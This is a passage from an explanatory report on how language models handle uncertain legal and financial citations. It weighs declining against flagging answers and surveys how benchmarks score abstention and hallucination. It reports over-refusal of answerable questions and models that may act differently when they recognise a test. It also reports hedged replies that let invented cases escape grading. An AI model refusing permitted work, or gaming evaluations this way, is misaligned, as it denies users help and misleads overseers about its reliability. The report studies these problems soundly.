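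Participants also didn't think a system's answers were more accurate when it sometimes refused to answer. They had no reason to, because half of the answers were false in every group. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would come to trust a model whose refusals removed its errors. Participants had nothing at stake, either. Someone a judge had fined for citing an invented case might rate a refusal more highly.

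*Learning from AVA* (2026) describes a deployed assistant for policy and development research that gives reasons when it declines to answer. One user found even its "I don't know" very useful. Another said that if it kept declining, "I'm just going to go and use Google." A third wanted it to suggest other places to look, as a helpful person would. These comments show the range of reactions but not how common each one is.

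People can lose the benefit of declining if they switch to another chatbot. In the invented example, the strict model gives ten wrong citations and declines to name a case for 500 people. If 100 of those people try a chatbot that has learned the same cases but always answers, they will get about 47 wrong citations, because the strict model declined the harder questions. The strict model's error rate would not include those errors.

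### How people react to warnings

Flagging a doubtful answer gives people less reason to leave than declining does, but it helps only if the warning changes what they do. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour, and reports mixed results from earlier experiments. Expressing uncertainty can change how much people rely on an answer, and access to sources may help them spot wrong ones, but citations can increase trust even when they support the answer only weakly. A doubtful citation may therefore increase trust even when it is flagged.

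Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested several kinds of warning on 192 people. Each person answered eight hard medical questions with help from a chatbot that was right on four of them. Everyone saw the same chatbot answers and could search the web or follow links. One group saw no measure of uncertainty, another saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, a third saw a score for each reasoning step, and a fourth saw uncertain words shaded red.

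Shading individual words, the version most like marking a doubtful page number, made people agree with the chatbot more often. The scores for each step made them check outside sources less. The single score lowered people's confidence in their own answers without making them agree more. None of the three reliably improved accuracy.

These results are evidence against using raw confidence scores as flags, but weaker evidence against warnings based on a record check. The scores came from GPT-4o-mini, an older model, and the researchers did not select them for quality. A sentence such as "I could not find this case in CourtListener" gives the reader a fact and a next step. Its first-person wording may also help, since Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did.

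Readers also differ in how much they check. In the experiment reported in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), some participants checked every chatbot answer and others never saw a need to. Participants agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot had a warm tone. Those who knew more about chatbots did better when the chatbot was wrong.

In the invented example, the model could give the 300 citations in the middle group with a warning instead of withholding them. Of these, 225 are right and 75 are wrong. If a correct citation is worth as much with a warning as without one and λ = 9, flagging beats declining only when readers catch more than two-thirds of the wrong ones. At λ = 390, the level that a brief with 20 citations might need, they have to catch more than 99%. Lawyers who look up every case could manage that, but the studies give no reason to expect it of users in general.

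### Who gains and who loses

A lawyer with a Westlaw subscription loses little whether the model flags a case or declines to give one. The lawyer can look up a flagged case in a minute or so, or search for a precedent directly if the model declines.

Someone facing eviction without a lawyer may have no legal help other than a chatbot. They have the most to gain from an explanation of the deadline, the possible defences and the facts the judge will need, but they are also badly placed to check a flagged citation. Free databases have gaps, so a failed search does not prove that the citation is invented. If the search does find the opinion, they still have to work out whether it supports the argument.

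People without lawyers would lose the most from a model that refuses legal questions, and could also lose the most from one that gives them doubtful citations. A model can avoid both harms by explaining the law freely and being strict about case names. American courts generally read filings from people without lawyers generously, so a clear account of the facts with no precedent will usually serve them better than one with an invented precedent. However, if the model is this strict, someone whose defence depends on one obscure ruling may never find it.

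People who most want a definite answer may be easier to mislead. Nahar and colleagues measured how much participants disliked uncertainty. Those who disliked it more saw less difference in accuracy between true and false answers, and they rated systems that refused questions lower than the system that never did. Most participants used AI frequently and many had degrees, so the study provides little evidence about litigants with less experience of chatbots.

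When a chatbot declines to give a citation, opposing parties and judges benefit because they don't have to search for cases that don't exist. Courts sometimes make the person who filed the citation pay for that search, but only after someone has done it. A user who considers only the benefit of a possible lead will want more flagged citations than is best for everyone involved.

In finance, whether a user can check a flagged figure depends more on the company than on the user. Anyone can check a revenue figure for a listed American company, but for most private companies a flag gives neither a bank analyst nor a small investor a way to verify the figure.

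### Strict declining or flagged answers

The best argument for strict declining is that a warning in a chat is lost when the user pastes the citation into a court filing, where the judge sees an ordinary citation. Withholding the citation prevents this even if the user is careless, rushed or unable to check it.

However, a user whose chatbot declines to cite a case may switch to one that guesses. A single developer can't prevent that, so the objection is serious for a public chatbot. It is weaker for a law firm or legal aid office that chooses which tools its staff use. Some AVA users' comments suggest that more people might also stay if the chatbot explained why it declined and recommended where to look. But explanations seem to lose their effect when refusals are frequent.

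The case for flagging uncertain citations is that they can still be useful leads. In the invented example, three-quarters of the flagged citations are right, and confirming a named case is much easier than finding one from nothing. Withholding them all also ignores differences in expertise, since a law librarian can check a citation more easily than someone who has never read an opinion.

A citation the model is unsure of helps only readers who can and do check it. A developer could preserve some of that benefit for everyone else by having the model give the legal rule, the court and a few search terms without naming the case. If the precedent exists, the search has a fair chance of finding it, and if the model was about to invent one, the user has no false citation to paste. This would need testing, because a search based on a false memory could still waste time or turn up a real case that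 doesn't fit.

Flagging unconfirmed citations makes sense for research by people who have a legal database. When someone asks for text to file in court, the model should leave out any citation it can't confirm and still write the rest. If it's unclear who is asking, leaving out unconfirmed case names is the safer default.

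## How the behaviour is measured

A model needs testing whether its developer chooses strict declining or flagged answers. Most tests produce a single score, and a developer can improve almost any such score without making the model better at recognizing its doubtful answers.

### Two models and seven scores

*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* describes two imaginary models. The cautious one answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right. The bold one answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. Out of 10,000 questions, the cautious model gives 495 right answers and 5 wrong ones, and the bold model gives 7,200 right answers and 800 wrong ones.

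| Measure | Calculation | Cautious | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | answers / all questions | 5% | 80% |
| Accuracy | right / all questions | 4.95% | 72% |
| Error rate among answers | wrong / answers | 1% | 10% |
| Hallucination rate, first version | wrong / all questions | 0.05% | 8% |
| Hallucination rate, second version | wrong / (wrong + declined) | 0.05% | 28.6% |
| Net score, λ = 1 | right − wrong, per 100 questions | 4.9 | 64 |
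| Net score, λ = 9 | right − 9 × wrong, per 100 questions | 4.5 | 0 |

Researchers call both versions the "hallucination rate", so two published rates may not be comparable. For the bold model, one version of the rate is more than three times the other.

The scores also treat declined questions differently. Accuracy counts them as failures, the first hallucination rate counts them as successes, and the net score counts them as zero. The penalty, λ, determines which model has the higher net score. The bold model is ahead until λ reaches about 8.4, so if these two models are the only choices, the bold one suits casual questions and the cautious one suits court filings.

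None of these scores shows which model is better at selecting which questions to decline. The bold model might also get 99% right if it answered only the 500 questions on which its confidence was highest. Withholding answers at random would also lower its hallucination rate, with no improvement in selection. If it answered only 5% of questions this way, it would give about 50 wrong answers, and the first hallucination rate would fall from 8% to 0.5%.

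A fair comparison therefore holds coverage equal. The tester ranks the bold model's answers by confidence, keeps the top 500 and counts the errors. Three errors (0.6%) would mean that the bold model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones better than the other model's does, while 20 errors (4%) would mean that it does so less well. The example doesn't include the ranking, so the result for this pair is unknown. Over-refusal is also unknown for both models, because it depends on what they would have answered if they hadn't declined.

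Repeating the count at every level of coverage gives the risk–coverage curve, which plots the error rate among answers against coverage. If a model's confidence is informative, the curve starts low and rises as the model answers more doubtful questions; otherwise it is flat. Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, where a smaller area is better, but this gives levels of coverage that nobody would choose as much weight as the others. A law firm would learn more from the coverage a model can reach at a 1% error rate.

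A model that has learned during training to decline questions has no threshold to adjust, so testing it gives one point rather than a curve. To compare it with another system, the tester has to adjust that system to the same coverage, as the researchers did when they compared TAPS with competing systems.

### AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience*, the test behind the Claude results in the previous section, was an early attempt to reward declining to answer on a public leaderboard. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) wrote its 6,000 questions for Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. The questions cover 42 topics (Anthropic counts 41) in six domains, including law and business.

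An AI agent running on GPT-5 drew the questions from authoritative sources, removed or rewrote ambiguous ones, and tried them on models from many laboratories to make sure they were hard. For example, one question asked which case addressed remoteness of damage, a point of contract law. The agent specified a Privy Council case from 2020 so that only one answer fits. Another question asks which county contained the 79-acre farm in *Loveless v. Diehl*, an Arkansas decision from 1963. Such questions test whether a model knows details of a real case, which is related to whether it invents cases but not the same.

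The models are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Another model marks each answer correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. The net score is the one used for the Claude models, with an error penalty of 1 and a scale from −100 to 100. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have put it fourth out of 36 models at the first release. The most cautious model still answered 42% of the questions. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version could lower the penalty to half a point. That would make the score less suitable for judging a model that drafts court filings.

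In October 2026, Artificial Analysis released a new version of its AA-Omniscience benchmark with 3,000 questions. It removed questions that had become too easy, dropped the 600 it had published, and added new ones, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Scores from the two versions are not comparable. On the old questions, Claude Fable 5.1 set an accuracy record of 67.2% in September and answered 93.4% of them, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 Sets Accuracy Record at 67.2%, but Hallucinates More* (2026). On the new questions, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Most models score lower on the new version, so the real improvement from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 is probably larger than 12 points.

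Those two figures imply that Fable 5.2 answers about 12% of the questions wrongly. Artificial Analysis uses the second kind of hallucination rate, with partly correct answers added to the denominator, so Fable's rate is about 12/21, or 57%. Fable answers the most questions correctly of any model on the list, but most of its other responses are wrong answers rather than partly correct ones or abstentions.

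Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. LFM3-1.7B is third, at 8%, and is tiny by current standards if its name gives its size in billions of parameters. A low hallucination rate doesn't mean users can trust a model's answers. If LFM3 answered 5% of the questions correctly (an invented figure), an 8% hallucination rate would mean it answered 8% of the remaining questions wrongly. That is 7.6% of all the questions, so 60% of the answers it gave would be false.

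The second hallucination rate has a stranger flaw, which affects Artificial Analysis' overall ranking of models. In that ranking, accuracy on this test has a weight of 10 and one minus the hallucination rate has a weight of 5. A model with 79 right answers, 12 wrong and 9 declined earns

10 × 0.79 + 5 × (1 − 12/21) = 10.04

If it learns the answer to one of the declined questions, it has 80 right, 12 wrong and 8 declined, and earns

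10 × 0.80 + 5 × (1 − 12/20) = 10.00

The model's score falls even though it gives one more right answer and no more wrong ones. The ranking still gives some credit for declining to answer, unlike nine of the ten benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues checked.

Artificial Analysis publishes its law and business results as a colour chart, without figures. In 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus was best on law and GPT-5.1 on business, so the model with the best overall score isn't always the right choice for a bank. The original public sample contained only a tenth of the questions, which Jackson and colleagues consider too few for results on a single subject. A law firm can't get a legal error rate from this test, so it would have to run its own.

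### AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models mostly on unanswerable questions, unlike AA-Omniscience, whose questions have answers. The researchers, at Meta, combined 20 sets of questions that include over 35,000 unanswerable ones. Some have no known answer, rest on a false premise, depend on opinion or have gone out of date. Others leave out a necessary fact, such as a dog's weight when asking for its dose of a drug prescribed by weight. The researchers made some of these incomplete questions by deleting the background from mathematics and science problems.

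The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions that the model declines. No model did well across all the question sets, and larger Llama models were hardly better than small ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning declined 24% less on average than the models they came from. They sometimes expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer. Longer reasoning raised their accuracy but usually made them decline even less. In a separate series of models, the reinforcement learning stage that rewarded checkable answers also reduced declining. Similarly, TruthRL's two-outcome reward eliminated declining.

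These models include GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the scores describe an earlier generation. The test's design is still useful, but none of its question sets is specifically about law or finance. Its check on over-refusal is also weak, because it uses precision, the share of declined questions that were unanswerable. If a test had 900 unanswerable questions and 100 answerable ones, a model that declined 800 of the first group and 80 of the second would have a precision of 91%, even though it declined four out of five questions it should have tried to answer.

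### Questions with no right article to name

A trap question asks for a provision that doesn't exist, so any specific answer is a fabrication and the grader doesn't have to judge relevance. Alrajeh (2026), in *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, used traps to compare the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, with the Saudi Personal Data Protection Law. One trap asks which article of the Saudi law sets the 72-hour deadline for reporting a data breach. No article does, because the deadline is in separate regulations. Another asks about Article 32, which a later decree repealed.

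Each law has 18 traps, 24 ordinary requests for an article number, and 18 yes-or-no questions, half of which pair an article with the wrong subject. In July 2026, Alrajeh asked three free models every question in both Arabic and English. The instructions always allowed the models to answer that no such article exists or that they were unsure. In the table, accuracy includes traps that the model correctly declined.

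| Accuracy | Questions in English | Questions in Arabic | GDPR | Saudi law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 63% | 58% | 89% | 29% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 55% | 64% | 91% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76% | 65% | 93% | 46% |

The language of the question made no consistent difference. On the traps, the models named an article in 30% of English replies and 31% of Arabic ones. The results varied much more by law. The models declined 89% of the GDPR traps but only 50% of the Saudi ones, and when they had to find a real article, they got 94–100% right for the GDPR and 7–40% for the Saudi law. Alrajeh attributes the gap to how much text about each law was in the training data. Nobody counted that text, but the explanation fits the theory that models fabricate most about facts that rarely appear in their training data.

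On answerable questions about the Saudi law, 40% of the wrong citations were within three articles of the right one, so a grader that accepted near misses would mark many of them correct. Stated confidence was at least 0.8 for 91% of the models' fabrications, so a threshold on stated confidence would have missed most of them.

The sample is small because limits on free accounts cut the planned 720 replies to 372, only 55 of them from Gemini. The gap between the two laws is far too large to be chance, but the study could easily have missed a modest effect of language. Results for single kinds of trap are very imprecise. For example, the models invented an article in six of nine replies about deadlines that are only in the regulations, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 30% to 93%.

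A model can pass every trap question by declining to answer anything, so a tester has to mix traps with answerable questions, as Alrajeh did. Traps are harder to write for case law than for statutes, because a statute has a fixed list of articles, while it is difficult to prove that no court has ruled on a point. Safer traps would ask what a court held in an invented case, after the tester has checked a full database to confirm that no real case has that name, or ask for a company's revenue in a year before it was founded.

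### When a real citation is missing from the database

In tests without traps, the tester usually checks the model's citations against a database, and the result depends on which database is used. Ovcharov measured the size of this effect in *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026). Four models answered 100 questions about Ukrainian law, citing articles of the country's legal codes. Software looked up each cited article in a database compiled from citations in Ukrainian court decisions and counted any that were missing as invented.

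When Ovcharov checked the models' citations against the first version of the database, which held about 467,000 citation records, 15–21% looked invented. Ten weeks later, the same source had produced a version with 331 million records. Ovcharov checked the same answers against it with the same software, and the rate fell to between 0.1% and 1.1%.

This happened, for example, with a fifth system, a legal search tool that Ovcharov analysed separately. Asked about liability for customs violations, the tool cited Articles 461 to 466 of the Customs Code, which are the articles on that subject. None of the court decisions in the small database cited them, so the software recorded six fabrications. A check against an independent register of legislation confirmed that all 54 different articles rejected for this tool using the small database were real.

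Rarely cited articles are the likeliest to be missing. If a database contains a random share *p* of all citation records, an article that courts have cited *k* times appears in it with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

A database with 1% of the records has a 99% chance of including an article with 500 citations, but about a 10% chance of including one with 10. Models are also worst at rarely mentioned items, so a tester who sees many failures on obscure law can't tell from the lookups whether they come from the model or the database.

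The large database rejected only four articles. Two were certainly false, because their numbers were higher than the last article in the code. One was real. Ovcharov couldn't classify the fourth, which may have been repealed. Neither database was useful for ranking the models, although the small one appeared to rank them, because with 100 questions the differences between models could have been due to chance.

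An earlier version of the same paper reported the high rates as genuine hallucination. They looked plausible partly because they were close to the 17–33% that Magesh and colleagues found in American legal products. But the two studies measured different things, so their agreement was only weak evidence that the rates were right.

Ovcharov expects the problem to be worse for case law but didn't test it. A calculation suggests how bad it could be. If a share *f* of a model's citations is false and the database lacks a share *m* of the genuine ones, the measured rate is

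f + (1 − f) × m

CourtListener had no match for about 10% of the genuine citations that Liu and colleagues looked up. If every unmatched citation were counted as invented, a model that invents 1% of its citations would appear to invent 10.9%. A model that cites more obscure cases would look worse still, even if it never invented anything. Liu and colleagues limited this problem by also using Westlaw when they measured ChatGPT.

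A tester without a complete database can report a range for how many citations are invented. The low end counts only citations that the record contradicts, for instance because a different case starts on that page. The high end also counts citations that the search didn't find.

### Mistakes by graders and hedged answers

When a lookup can't settle how to score a reply, another language model usually grades it. AbstentionBench used Llama 3.1 8B to decide whether a reply counted as declining, and the grader agreed with human labels 88% of the time. If it is equally likely to misjudge replies that decline and replies that don't, a model that declines 90% of the time appears to decline 80% of the time, and one that declines 10% of the time appears to decline 20%. Such errors make models look more alike but don't change their ranking.

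The same accuracy would be too low to measure a rare fault. If a model fabricates 1% of its citations, a grader that is right 88% of the time would correctly flag 0.88% of all citations and wrongly flag another 11.88%. The measured rate would be about 12.8%, nearly all of it from the grader's mistakes.

Graders also follow instructions that may not suit citations or figures. Under the instructions printed with AA-Omniscience, the grader should accept "100.2 million" when the reference figure for a company's earnings is 100 million, but mark "28.1 million" only partly correct when the reference is 28. An analyst would want one rule for both. Section numbers must match exactly, which is the right rule for law.

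Changing the grader can change scores even if the tested models stay the same. When Artificial Analysis (2026) switched its grader to GPT-5.6 Luna in August, most models moved by less than a point in the overall ranking. That ranking combines several tests, so scores on AA-Omniscience alone could have changed more.

Hedged replies are a bigger loophole. In one of AA-Omniscience's grading examples, the model says it doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The grader must mark this as not attempted. AbstentionBench also counts answers with caveats as declining. A model that hedges can therefore keep supplying invented cases without being marked wrong. This probably has little effect on AA-Omniscience, where models have to reply with the answer alone, but it could hide most of the invented answers in a test of ordinary chat.

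### Leaked, difficult and recognizable questions

If test questions leak into training data, a model can learn the answers without learning when to decline. It might memorize that Article 32 of the Saudi law no longer exists and still invent articles of other laws. Artificial Analysis keeps most of its questions private and compares scores on the public and private ones. Across 86 models, the average difference was 0.2 points when the new version came out. This is weak evidence against leaks because the public set was new, but it is a useful baseline, since a gap that opened later would be a warning sign.

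Testers often choose difficult prompts because easy ones may produce too few errors to measure. AA-Omniscience and OpenAI's high-stakes test both do this. This selection can exaggerate progress. Suppose a model makes errors at random in 10% of its replies, and a tester collects 100 prompts where it failed. A new model that is no better will fail on about 10 of them, which looks like a 90% drop in errors. Real errors are less random than this, so the distortion is usually smaller. The tester can remove it by running the old model on the same prompts again and comparing the new model against that second run.

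A model may also behave differently if it picks up signs that it is being tested. Models sometimes write in their reasoning that a prompt looks like an evaluation. A model might decline to give a citation more often if it recognizes a hallucination test, and guess more often if it treats the prompt as a quiz. One check is to ask the same legal question both as a bare exam question and within a realistic conversation with a hurried lawyer. If the model declines much more often in one form than the other, its exam score is a poor guide to its behaviour in practice. Such a gap wouldn't prove that the model had recognized the test, because ordinary changes in wording also affect behaviour, as they did when GPT-5-mini was told to guess.

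### How many clean trials a claim needs

A developer may want to claim that a model almost never invents a citation. If the true rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no fabrication in *n* trials is

(1 − p)^n

When the true rate of invention *p* is 3/*n*, the chance that all *n* trials are clean, meaning nothing was invented, is about 5%. So after *n* clean trials, the developer can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3/*n*. For example, the developer can claim a rate below 3% after 100 clean trials, but needs 2,995 to claim a rate below 1 in 1,000.

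One fabrication raises the required number of trials to about 4,740, and two raise it to about 6,300. To have a fair chance of passing, a model needs a true fabrication rate well below the claimed one. A model with a true rate of 1 in 2,000 satisfies the claim, but it would complete 3,000 trials without a fabrication only 22% of the time.

Several things make the real requirement larger:

- Only answers count as trials. If the model declines 60% of requests, the tester needs about 7,500 requests to collect 3,000 answers.
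- The checker misses some false items. GPT-5 found 84% of the errors in Liu and colleagues' benchmark. With a checker like that, a claim of 1 in 1,000 needs about 3,550 answers with no detected fabrication.
- Citations in the same brief are probably not independent. If 250 briefs contain 12 citations each, there are 3,000 citations but only 250 briefs. With a correlation of 0.3 between citations in a brief (an invented figure), they are worth about 700 independent trials, enough for a claim of 0.43%. For whole briefs, 250 clean ones support only a claim that fewer than 1.2% contain a fabrication.

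Comparing two models takes large samples too. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 1% and 2%, a tester needs about 2,300 answers from each model. Many tests in law and finance are much smaller, so small differences between models on those tests are mostly noise.

Like a calibrated threshold, the bound holds only for the kind of request in the test.

### A test protocol

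The following procedure is for a legal chatbot. For a financial chatbot, the tester would replace the citations with figures and check each figure's company, period and unit.

1. Before running anything, fix the limits the model has to meet and the mix of requests. Include famous cases, obscure ones and traps, in proportions that resemble the intended use, and keep the questions private.
2. Test the product as users will get it, with the same system prompt and search tools. Run part of the set with search switched off, and part with a user who insists on an answer or asks again.
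3. Count any reply that names a specific case as an answer, however hedged, and note whether it carries a specific warning.
4. Look up every citation and sort the results into confirmed, contradicted and not found. Have a person check the last two groups in a fuller database, along with a random sample of the confirmed ones to see whether the cases support the point.
5. Return to the answerable requests that the model declined and tell it to give its best guess. The share it now gets right is an estimate of over-refusal.
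6. Publish the counts together, separately for each kind of request, with upper bounds on the error rates.

Here is what the result might look like for 3,000 answerable requests and 1,000 traps, with invented numbers and one citation per answer:

| Result | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable requests that the model answered | 2,100 of 3,000 | Coverage 70% |
| Citations that the record contradicts | 12 of 2,100 | 0.6% |
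| Contradicted or still not found | 42 of 2,100 | 2.0% |
| Declined, but right when pressed | 270 of 3,000 | Over-refusal 9% |
| Traps where the model named a case | 15 of 1,000 | 1.5% |

If retraining cuts this model's contradicted citations from 12 to 4, readers can find the reason in the other rows. If coverage stays near 70%, the model knows more or is better at choosing which questions to answer. If coverage drops to 40% and over-refusal rises to 30%, the model is mostly just answering less.
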